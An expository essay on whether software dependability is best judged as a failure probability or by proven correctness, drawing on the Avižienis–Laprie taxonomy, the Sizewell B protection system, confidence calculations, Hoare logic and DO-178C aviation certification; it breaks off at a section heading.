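# Probabilistic and absolute notions of dependability in software and AI systems

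## What dependability means and how it is measured

Dependability is the ability of a computer system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Engineers use the word to cover several older terms, including reliability, availability and safety. The vocabulary grew out of a joint committee that two professional bodies set up in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard statement of it.

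A reactor protection system is a convenient example because it has one job and rarely has to do it. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the United Kingdom, the protection system shuts the reactor down ("trips" it) when conditions become dangerous. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the system's two channels, either of which can trip the reactor. The primary channel runs on about 100,000 lines of code. The secondary channel is much simpler and hard-wired, and it needs no software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary channel's code contained no mistakes, so the requirement was instead that the channel fail on no more than one demand in a thousand.

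Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which stresses justification because people often trust systems without good reason. The alternate is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Laprie explains in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* that the alternate definition sets a threshold for when a system that has failed stops being dependable. Systems usually do fail, and the original definition doesn't settle where that point lies. For example, the primary channel at Sizewell B would still meet its requirement if it missed one demand in ten thousand over the long run, but not if it missed five in a thousand. Such a threshold leaves room for some failures, although a buyer can set the acceptable number at zero.

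Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment; one can also think of it as reliability that counts only catastrophic failures. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is its ability to undergo repair and modification. Security combines availability and integrity with a further attribute, confidentiality. These attributes can conflict. For example, a protection system that shut down a reactor at every brief fluctuation in a sensor reading would be very safe, but the power station would produce very little power.

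### From fault to failure

The words "fault", "error" and "failure" have separate meanings here, although they are often synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service that a user can see.

Suppose that a programmer working on the primary channel types a wrong constant into a routine that runs only when two sensors disagree during start-up. This fault may lie dormant for years. When the sensors finally disagree, the routine runs and stores a coolant temperature that is too low, which is an error. Another routine may overwrite the value before anything uses it, and then the error has no effect. If instead the value reaches the trip logic and the channel does not trip the reactor when it should, the channel has failed. The reactor may still be safe, because a component's failure is only a fault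 in the larger system that contains it, and the hard-wired channel can still trip the reactor. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large programs are elusive in this way, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that engineers find hard to reproduce.

Where the chain begins is partly a matter of choice. The programmer may have mistyped the constant because the specification was unclear, and the specification may have been unclear because its writer was in a hurry. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a forerunner of the 2004 paper, that the concept of a fault serves to stop this regress, and so they define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A maintenance engineer and a chip physicist may therefore attribute the same error to different faults.

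Failures, at the other end of the chain, can also be "subjective and disputable", as the 2004 paper acknowledges. Its taxonomy defines failure relative to what the system is meant to do, which may differ from what the written specification requires. A protection system could meet its specification exactly and still fail to stop a reactor that it should have stopped. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise the event as a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

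### What "relative" and "probabilistic" rule out

In their taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues write that engineers should consider the extent to which a system has the attributes "in a relative, probabilistic, sense, and not in an absolute, deterministic sense". They reason that faults are unavoidable, so no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure.

The paper denies only that a whole system in service can have an attribute completely. Such a system includes hardware that decays and operators who make mistakes, and it faces intruders who look for weaknesses. The denial leaves open whether a particular program matches a particular specification. Elsewhere, the paper treats correctness as a narrower concept that is "only binary", whereas the dependence of one system on another can take a range of values.

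Avižienis and colleagues also did not promise that a number would always be available. Their introduction says that the field had reached no consensus on measures. Later they list safety with respect to accidental development faults among the things that engineers considered unfeasible to evaluate, or that gave no significant result when evaluated. This is awkward for a probabilistic view of software, because accidental development faults are the ordinary kind of software fault.

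Even if dependability is "never total", it need not be "probabilistic", because a property can come in degrees without being a probability. Some aerospace specifications list the faults that a system must tolerate, in shorthand such as "fail-operational, fail-safe", meaning that the system keeps working after one fault and goes to a safe state after the next. Other things equal, a system that survives two faults is more dependable than one that survives only one, and this comparison does not use probability.

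"Relative" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that dependability is a matter of degree, or that a claim about dependability holds only in relation to something else, such as a specification, an environment, or a user. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, emphasize this dependence on circumstances. They observe that engineers speak loosely of a product's reliability but mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

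The usual tool for describing the environment is the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. In practice it is a probability distribution over the inputs and conditions that the system meets. The profile can determine whether a system meets its requirement. Suppose the primary channel contains a single fault, which makes it miss every demand that arises during start-up and no others. At a plant where one demand in 10,000 comes during start-up, the channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and easily meets its requirement. At a plant where the share is one in 100, the same code fails on one demand in 100 and misses the requirement by a factor of ten.

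A yes-or-no property can depend on circumstances in this way. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Perfection in this sense has no degrees, but a claim that software is perfect in one environment does not carry over to another. So an engineer who rejects failure rates for software because correctness does not come in degrees can still accept that every claim about a program is relative to a specification and a setting.

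### Choosing a measure

Littlewood and Strigini match four common measures to the kinds of system that they suit.

| Measure | What it states | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand (pfd) | The chance that the system fails when the next demand arrives | Safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor shutdown system |
| Failure rate | The expected number of failures per hour of operation | Systems that continuously control a dangerous process |
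| Probability of mission survival | The chance of completing a mission without failure | Systems with a natural mission time |
| Availability | The share of time during which the system is ready for correct service | Systems where the loss grows with the length of an outage, such as a telephone switch or an airline's booking system |

A failure rate would be a poor measure for the reactor example, because the protection system spends nearly all its hours waiting for a demand, and those hours barely test its trip logic. The pfd alone does not measure how often the plant is in danger, so an analyst multiplies it by the frequency of demands. With one demand a year and a pfd of one in a thousand, the channel alone would miss a demand about once in a thousand years; with ten demands a year, it would miss one about once a century. The pfd also leaves out unnecessary trips. Littlewood and Rushby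 treat those separately, as failures of commission, and point out that letting either of two channels trip the reactor makes missed trips rarer but may make unnecessary ones more common.

The other measures convert into one another under simple assumptions. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of completing a mission of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Over the long run, availability equals the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. Systems with the same availability can therefore fail at very different rates. A system that runs for 1,000 hours and then goes down for one hour has an availability of about 99.9 per cent, and so does a system that runs for 1,000 seconds and then goes down for one second. Littlewood and Strigini think the frequent short outages are probably more dangerous for air traffic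 control, so they would track the rate of incidents as well as the total time lost.

Engineers often state availability in "nines". Laprie's conversion puts five nines, or 99.999 per cent, at about five and a quarter minutes of outage a year. The US Federal Aviation Administration originally limited complete outages of its planned air traffic control system, the Advanced Automation System, to three seconds a year. Avižienis and colleagues report that a new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit a hundredfold, to five minutes. They cite the case as an example of a specification with a very high requirement that had no justification.

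### Wear, design and two kinds of uncertainty

Numbers like these were used for hardware before software. The main cause of hardware failure was physical decay. Components fail at unpredictable times, and two identical components usually fail at different times, so a spare gives real protection. A design fault is a mistake in specification, design, code or training, and it is present in every copy. If two identical copies of the primary channel received the same readings, both would store the same wrong temperature and neither would send a signal. Protection against such a fault requires a second channel with a different design, which is one advantage of the hard-wired channel at Sizewell B.

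The two do not correspond neatly to hardware and software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a complex function built purely in hardware may be as hard to validate as the same function in software, because the design faults come from the complexity. They also note that the most frequently quoted dependability requirement, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil airliners, excluded software faults.

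A probability of failure on demand (pfd) expresses uncertainty about events. Littlewood and Rushby use the example of a coin. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, however much they study the coin. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the coin is biased, and by how much, is called epistemic, and it shrinks as the tosses accumulate. Similarly, "this channel fails on one demand in 10,000" is a statement about events, and an assessor can be more or less sure that it is true. From here on, "confidence" means the probability that a claim is true given the evidence for it.

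The two uncertainties combine, and doubt about the claim can easily dominate. An assessor might be 99 per cent confident that the primary channel's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and cautiously assume that the channel is certain to fail if she is wrong. Her probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in a hundred, and nearly all of it comes from the one per cent of doubt. Her assumption is harsh, but even if she assumes that the pfd would be 10⁻² if she is wrong, the result is about two in 10,000, twice the claimed pfd.

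The secondary channel either contains a design fault that could make it fail or it does not, and future demands will not change this. Because regulators cannot be certain which is the case, Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and assign a probability to its imperfection. They interpret that probability as a frequency by imagining that the channel's program was drawn at random from all the programs the same development effort might have produced, though they admit that this takes more imagination than the coin example.

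### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini, following a 1989 paper by D. R. Miller, justify a rate as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour by considering a whole fleet rather than a single aircraft. One aircraft will fly perhaps 100,000 hours in its life, but a thousand aircraft that each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years accumulate roughly 10⁸ hours. If a critical system fails catastrophically at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of failures across the fleet is 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.1. An airliner has many critical systems. If ten of them only just met the requirement, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime would be one, and the probability of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

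American rules set a similar standard in words. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Lesser failures may happen more often. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft set the figure at 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures and 10⁻³ for minor ones. These figures put numbers on the taxonomy's threshold of frequency and severity.

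The fleet's 0.1 can arise in two different ways. Every hour of flight might carry the same very small risk, in which case the number describes how the aircraft behave. Or there might be one chance in ten that the design contains a fault that is certain to cause a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet within the 30 years, and nine chances in ten that it contains no such fault. The number then describes what people know about the design.

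Advocates of the probabilistic view hold that nobody can guarantee that a complex system is free of faults or predict the demands it will face, so a claim about its dependability has to be a probability. Their opponents reply that software does not wear out, and that for any given input a program either meets its specification or does not. They argue that a failure rate reflects the inputs the program happened to receive and does not establish whether the program is correct.

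## The case for judging dependability as a probability

The probabilistic view dates from a time when computers failed mainly because their parts broke. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the first electronic computers, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, had such unreliable components that engineers used two copies of a circuit and compared the results, or used three and took a majority vote. Probability suits this kind of engineering. If each of three circuits gives a wrong result once in 100 uses, and they fail independently, two or more will be wrong at the same time only about three times in 10,000.

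The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) formed its working group on dependable computing in 1980, and the group was one of the two bodies behind the joint committee on vocabulary. Seven position papers followed in 1982. Jean-Claude Laprie, of the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, synthesized them in 1985 and then led the work on a 1992 book that set out the concepts in five languages. Another revision began in 1995 and led to the 2004 taxonomy. A 2001 forerunner of the taxonomy already contains the sentence about a "relative, probabilistic" sense, almost word for word.

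By then the vocabulary covered design mistakes and deliberate attacks as well as broken parts. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, studied what this meant for software. They did not think that programs wear out as hardware does. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design" and says that none of the reliability theory developed for hardware is relevant to it. He wanted to keep expressing dependability as a probability of failure and to find new theory to support such claims.

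### The argument in four premises

Put together from the work of Laprie and the London group, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can exclude every fault from a complex system.
2. People depend on systems that sometimes fail, so they need to know how often and how badly a system will fail.
3. Engineers and regulators already state the surrounding risks, such as broken parts and human error, as numbers.
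4. A risk calculation that leaves out software has a gap in it, and nobody can rely on its total.

If these are right, a claim about the dependability of software should be a probability too.

### Are faults unavoidable?

Avižienis and colleagues support the first premise by identifying a weakness in each defence against faults. Design rules prevent some faults, but rules that people can work with are imperfect. Reviewers and testers miss some of the remaining faults, and a repair may introduce a new one. Bought-in components usually contain faults too. Fault-tolerance mechanisms, and the software tools used to build everything else, are also designs and so can contain design faults. Even the specification that people check all of this against probably contains mistakes.

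This is an argument from experience. It gives good reason to expect faults in a large program, but it does not prove that a fault-free program is impossible. The argument is stronger for hardware, where any component will eventually fail.

Littlewood concedes that an absolute claim may be credible for a very simple system. In a footnote he says that he might believe someone who claimed a failure rate of zero, but would not believe the same person if they claimed 10⁻⁹ per hour, although zero is the stronger claim. Someone claiming zero can argue by logic that the system is too simple to hide a design fault, while someone claiming 10⁻⁹ admits that there may be faults and has to show that their effect is extremely small. Littlewood adds that he had never seen a computer system in use for which a claim of zero was plausible.

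The claim that faults are unavoidable is therefore an empirical generalisation about complex designs, and better methods could weaken it. However, the argument can rest on uncertainty instead, since a program may be free of faults without anyone being able to know this. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues start from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and allow one possible exception, exhaustive testing in specialised situations, which they believe is very rare. This premise is much easier to defend, but it changes the meaning of the probability, part of which now describes the assessor's knowledge instead of the program.

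### Depending on systems that fail

Littlewood kept using his word processor even though it caused him frequent minor crises. He also mentions computer-assisted surgery on terminally ill patients, for whom even a low probability of success may be better than no operation, so insisting on perfect software would not help them.

But people may depend on a system without good reason. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and point out that people may accept it without thinking, or unwillingly because they have no alternative. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe users of office software who blame themselves when the program fails and have come to expect little better. So the second premise shows that the frequency and severity of failures matter to anyone deciding whether to use a system. It doesn't show what frequency is acceptable,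 or that anyone can find out the actual frequency.

### The gap in the calculation

In the Airbus A320's fly-by-wire system, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. If the computers fail completely, the pilot can move only the rudder and the tail trim. Littlewood explains that the requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour came from dividing an overall figure of 10⁻⁷ for the aircraft among its many critical subsystems.

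Suppose there are 100 such subsystems, one of which is software. The other 99 together contribute 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the analysts refuse to give a figure for the software, they can either count its failure rate as zero, which assumes it is perfect, or leave the total blank. Yet the software's true rate could be 10⁻⁶ per hour, which alone is ten times the allowance for the whole aircraft. For this reason Littlewood and Strigini want a single probabilistic language for hardware failures, human failures and design faults.

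The licensing of Sizewell B shows how engineers can use such figures. The primary channel was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁴, but experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported this. Analysts then reexamined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simple hard-wired channel. They could rely less on one channel and more on the other only because the claim for each was a number. Littlewood thinks they were also lucky, since by then it was too late to extend the hard-wired channel without a long delay.

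However, engineers may not have a sound value for every probability a calculation needs. Littlewood calls the 10⁻⁹ for the A320 a crude allocation and thinks it far beyond what software of that complexity can achieve. Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers also had no accepted basis in probability theory for security against intentional faults. Littlewood mentions Dempster–Shafer theory and possibility theory as plausible alternatives to probability for representing uncertainty when data are missing and engineers must rely on expert judgement. He prefers probability, and he suggests that Bayesian methods may make it easier to combine different kinds of evidence.

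Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, describe practitioners they respect who think that nobody can measure the probability of failure from design faults. These practitioners believe that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts engineers to delude themselves. They would rather improve the methods of assurance and leave the results unquantified. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's work to defend existing practice. They argued that, since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify aircraft software under the guidance document DO-178B without that evidence.

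Littlewood and Strigini reply that these two groups disagree about which practices give better assurance that a certified system will have few enough accidents, and that nobody can settle the disagreement without talking about frequencies. This is a good reply to anyone who recommends a method because it makes systems safer, but it does not address the complaint that the frequency may be impossible to establish for a particular system.

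### A claim and the confidence in it

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence and epistemic uncertainty. A claim such as "this system has a pfd below 10⁻⁴" is never certain, because people can doubt the evidence and assumptions behind it. Littlewood and Strigini would state that doubt as a second probability.

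Sizewell B had shown the need for this. Bishop and colleagues observe that it was unclear how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, how far his confidence in 10⁻⁴ fell short, and whether "sufficiently confident" meant that he could treat the number as true. After the plant was licensed, engineers ran extensive tests that represented real operation, and the results raised confidence in the same 10⁻³ claim to a high level.

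In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. If the tests match the operational profile and the testers would notice every failure, this gives 99 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The same evidence gives different confidence in other bounds on the pfd. If an assessor starts by treating every possible pfd as equally likely, her confidence that it is below p after n failure-free demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹.

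| Claim about the pfd | Confidence after 4,602 demands without failure | Confidence after 29,955 demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ | 99% | Above 99.99% |
| Below 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% | Above 99.99% |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same system, and only the assessor's knowledge differs. The claim that "the tests support a pfd of 10⁻⁴" is incomplete without a confidence level, because the shorter test supports it with 37 per cent confidence and the longer one with 95 per cent. Many readers thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for software, but the two replied that they had not. Any limit applies to a claim and its confidence level together, and it differs between a protection system of a few lines of code and an air traffic control network.

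### What the doubt costs

A plant's risk calculation needs one number for each component, so an analyst has to combine the claimed bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) with the confidence in that bound. Bishop and colleagues derive a general formula by cautiously assuming that the system always fails if the claim is false. If an expert has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is below y, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most x + y − xy.

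With 95 per cent confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴, the bound is about one in 20. With 99.9 per cent confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, it is about one in 500. The weaker claim, held with more confidence, is therefore much more useful in the plant's calculation.

Bishop and colleagues apply the formula to reasoning they recall from the Sizewell discussions. Some people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, they could conservatively treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. On the expert's opinion alone, this works only if his confidence in 10⁻⁴ is at least 99.91 per cent, which is much more than "reasonably confident" usually means.

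The bound is so high because it allows for the possibility that the system always fails, which a single success rules out. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the bound is 0.010495. After only 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.000573. More successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

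### Why a low figure can be useful

A probabilistic analysis may show that there are only limited grounds for confidence that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini call this "a benefit, not a defect" of the approach. The doubt was there before the analysis, and a regulator who knows about it can ask for more evidence, refuse the system, or accept a less strict requirement for the first years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini want that last choice to be made openly, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

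One alternative to judging dependability as a probability is to certify that the developers followed good practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that the standard's users had not agreed on what compliance lets anyone claim about a system's dependability. Meanwhile, some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of Sizewell B needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and the one for the EPR, a reactor then proposed for the United Kingdom, needed 10⁻⁹.

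British regulators partly accepted this argument. After Sizewell B, a study group chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors recommended that official guidance recognise the importance of confidence. British safety law already expected risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and someone in the group suggested a companion rule, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote. The nuclear industry's revised principles of 2006 require independent "confidence-building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier checks the finished software, but they do not require a figure.

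A confidence figure also has a weakness: it usually depends on somebody's judgement. Bishop and colleagues accept that experts find it hard to state their beliefs as probabilities, even for one or two values of the pfd. Littlewood cites evidence that scientists, including physicists, underestimate their own errors, and he thinks software engineers are probably no better. If an overconfident assessor reports 95 per cent confidence, the regulator learns little about the real doubt, and the worry about self-delusion then applies to the confidence figure instead of the failure rate.

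The remedy is to check such judgements against what later happens, which requires records. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting them. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, had improved over the previous 20 years, but there were no data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

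## The case for judging software by correctness

The researchers who developed program proof in the 1960s wanted to know whether a program was correct, and they could not learn this from an estimate of how often it would fail. Many engineers who certify aircraft software also reject failure rates. They seldom have a proof of the whole program and rely instead on reviewed requirements, controlled development and thorough tests.

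### Why testing is not enough

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, describes a computer at his university that, according to its manual, had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The circuit would therefore perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life. Dijkstra still wanted all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will use. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" wants to reason about the product without knowing the two values. An operational profile would show which values are likely, but Dijkstra thought programmers should not need to know.

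Someone who treats a circuit as a black box can test only a sample of its inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Sampling works better for physical objects because they usually behave continuously, so a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Jackson (2009) points out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that software is not continuous, so a successful test on one input does not show what will happen on a similar one. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that establishing correctness requires examining the program's internal structure.

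Dijkstra also worried about the size of programs. If each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of about pᴺ of being correct. With 1,000 components that are each 99 per cent likely to be correct, that is about four in 100,000. So even Dijkstra used a probability, but it was the probability that a program is correct, not how often it fails.

### One proof for every input

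In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare calls programming "an exact science" because in principle people can deduce everything a program will do from its text. Leroy, in *How can we reason about software?* (2021), traces this idea back to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes.

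His example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r.

1. Set r to x, and set q to 0.
2. As long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q.

For x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while q goes from 0 to 3. The program then stops with the correct answer, 3 remainder 2.

The precondition is that x and y are non-negative integers. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r < y. To prove it, Hoare uses an equation that stays true throughout, x = r + y × q:

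- After step 1, r is x and q is 0, so the right-hand side is x + y × 0, which is x.
- Suppose the equation holds before a subtraction. The program then replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1. The new right-hand side is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which equals r + y × q, so it is still x.
- The program stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means that r < y.

Both parts of the postcondition therefore hold whenever the program finishes. The argument doesn't depend on particular values of x and y, so it covers every pair, including 17 and 5. If x and y are 27-bit numbers, these few lines of algebra cover as many pairs as there were for Dijkstra's multiplier.

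The proof also doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up. In the earlier example of a channel that missed every demand during start-up, the same code was a hundred times less reliable at one plant than at another. A proof that covered every demand would hold at both plants.

However, the proof shows only that the result is correct if the program finishes, and when y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever. Hoare warns that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. Requiring y > 0 in the precondition ensures that this program stops, because every subtraction then lowers r by at least 1. A tester who drew pairs of 27-bit numbers at random would pick y = 0 about once in 134 million draws, so a million tests would almost certainly miss the problem, though a careless reader of the proof could miss it too.

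Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove the compiler and the hardware design correct as well. They could then predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". On this view, failure rates apply to the electronics, which wear out, and not to the program. He expected proof to save money, because testing often took more than half the time spent on a project. But he admitted that programmers would not routinely prove substantial programs correct until they had much more powerful techniques, and that doing so would not be easy even then.

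### What DO-178C requires instead

Some engineers reject failure rates for software but do not expect a proof of correctness instead. Nick Tudor works for D-RisQ, a British company that sells formal verification tools. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (Tudor, 2020), a message to a system safety mailing list, he argues that software has no wear-out mechanism, so its "reliability" is "somewhat meaningless". He would rather see a reason to trust the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes mechanical engineers who want a reliability figure for the software component and are unhappy to hear that it is either 1 or 0. The paper began a dispute about whether software failures can count as random, but its case for aviation practice does not depend on the outcome.

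That practice follows DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with few changes to the core of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. Engineers first ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or did something unintended. Each program then gets a level, from A to E, based on the worst effect it could contribute to. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) gives the number of objectives that DO-178B attached to each level. The frequencies below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

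| Software level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable frequency of that condition, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ or less | 65 |
| C | Major | About 10⁻⁵ or less | 57 |
| D | Minor | About 10⁻³ or less | 28 |

The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and strict version control. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People outside the development team must do some of the work, and the amount depends on the level.

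Level A also requires a demanding form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust after landing only if the left and right landing gear are both compressed. Three tests are enough: one with both compressed, one with only the left and one with only the right.

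Testers have to derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Rushby points out that, besides making the testing thorough, this forces engineers to write requirements about as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

In the passages that Daniels and Tudor quote, DO-178C warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level, or to use such a rate in a safety assessment as they would a hardware failure rate. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the structure of the code or the rate at which developers find defects, on the grounds that the methods available at the time did not provide "results in which confidence can be placed".

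This position is narrower than Tudor's because it rules out two ways of obtaining a failure rate but leaves open whether a program has one. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a commercial web page, lists a failure rate beside each level, which a reader could easily mistake for a property of the software. The rates in the table above apply to failure conditions of the aircraft.

Rushby sees a "conundrum" in the fact that the aircraft-level requirements are frequencies, while the software objectives all concern correctness and a higher level just has more of them. Between levels B and A, the tolerable frequency falls by a factor of 100, yet DO-178B adds only one objective, along with more independent checking. Nobody had written down an argument connecting the extra work to the lower frequency.

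### Accidents without a coding error

The reverse-thrust rule in the MC/DC example is close to one on a real aircraft. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in heavy winds. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the software kept reverse thrust disabled until both main landing gears were under compression. The software met its specification, but the aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it ran off the end of the runway into an embankment.

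Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that software-related accidents "are usually caused by flawed requirements", as Daniels and Tudor quote her. She treats safety and reliability as different properties, because every component can meet its specification while the components together cause an accident.

Daniels and Tudor give two more cases. In 2007, an A320 overran the runway at São Paulo after the pilot pulled only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. Under one requirement, neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose fully down after a sensor had failed, as its requirements specified.

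Four well-known accidents do not establish a general pattern, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Rushby, relying on incident reports and anecdote, reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The National Research Council's committee also judged that wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings cause far more failures than coding errors.

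Interactions between systems are harder to foresee than a flaw in one requirement. In one incident that Rushby cites, the slats on the front of the wings retracted during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. For this reason, the FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, not software separately.

Leveson's remedy is hazard analysis, in which analysts start from an accident they want to prevent and work backwards through everything that could cause it. For the A320, they might start with "the aircraft is on the ground and cannot slow down" and ask when the landing-gear rule could contribute. This could lead them to the assumption that an aircraft on the ground always has both gears compressed. The National Research Council says only that such an analysis "might" have exposed the mistake.

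A failure rate could easily hide the specification error behind the Warsaw landing. If testers had simulated a million landings and compared every output with the specification, they would have recorded no failures, even on landings where the software wrongly withheld reverse thrust. Someone who favours failure rates can rightly reply that the standard taxonomy defines failure by what the system is meant to do, so the Warsaw landing should count. But the testers could count it only after somebody had noticed that the specification was wrong.

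However, Leveson's argument is just as much a problem for proof. Hoare's method would have proved the landing-gear program correct, because the program satisfied its postcondition. Most of the DO-178B objectives have the same limitation, since they involve checking software against requirements that may be unsafe.

### What numbers do to the people who use them

Another objection to failure rates is that, in practice, the targets can be poorly founded. Jackson describes developers and certifiers who talk confidently of "five nines", meaning that a system should survive 100,000 hours or commands before it fails. One buyer of such systems remarked, "It's amazing how quickly 10⁵ hours comes around." The American air traffic control system was meant to have no more than three seconds' outage a year, but Jackson notes that collecting the data to check this limit would have taken ten years. The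 government cancelled the project after spending several billion dollars.

Daniels and Tudor worry that a favourable reliability figure might replace reviews and proofs, which can find faults before software enters service. Companies were pressing regulators to accept off-the-shelf software in safety-critical systems if it had run long enough without trouble, even if it had not been developed to any standard. Daniels and Tudor think this would create exaggerated confidence, since a long record of use does not remove any faults.

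But following a standard can also encourage self-deception. The National Research Council's committee criticised a culture in which producers comply with DO-178 and then claim their software is dependable, without direct evidence about the software. Jackson, whose article builds on the committee's study, adds that MC/DC testing is extremely costly and that studies had not yet confirmed its benefits.

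Jackson and the committee both think that one number cannot express how dependable a system is, because some failures matter much more than others. A radiotherapy machine may sometimes be unavailable, but it must never give an overdose. The committee still wanted numbers, preferably one for each important property. In its example, a railway signal might wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours. Separate rates avoid lumping different failures together, but they do not make the rate for a wrong "go" any easier to verify.

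In the mailing-list exchange that Tudor joined, John Spriggs of the British air traffic company NATS observed that some people who say software failure rates cannot be quantified still set numerical requirements for software availability.

### The record of certified aircraft software

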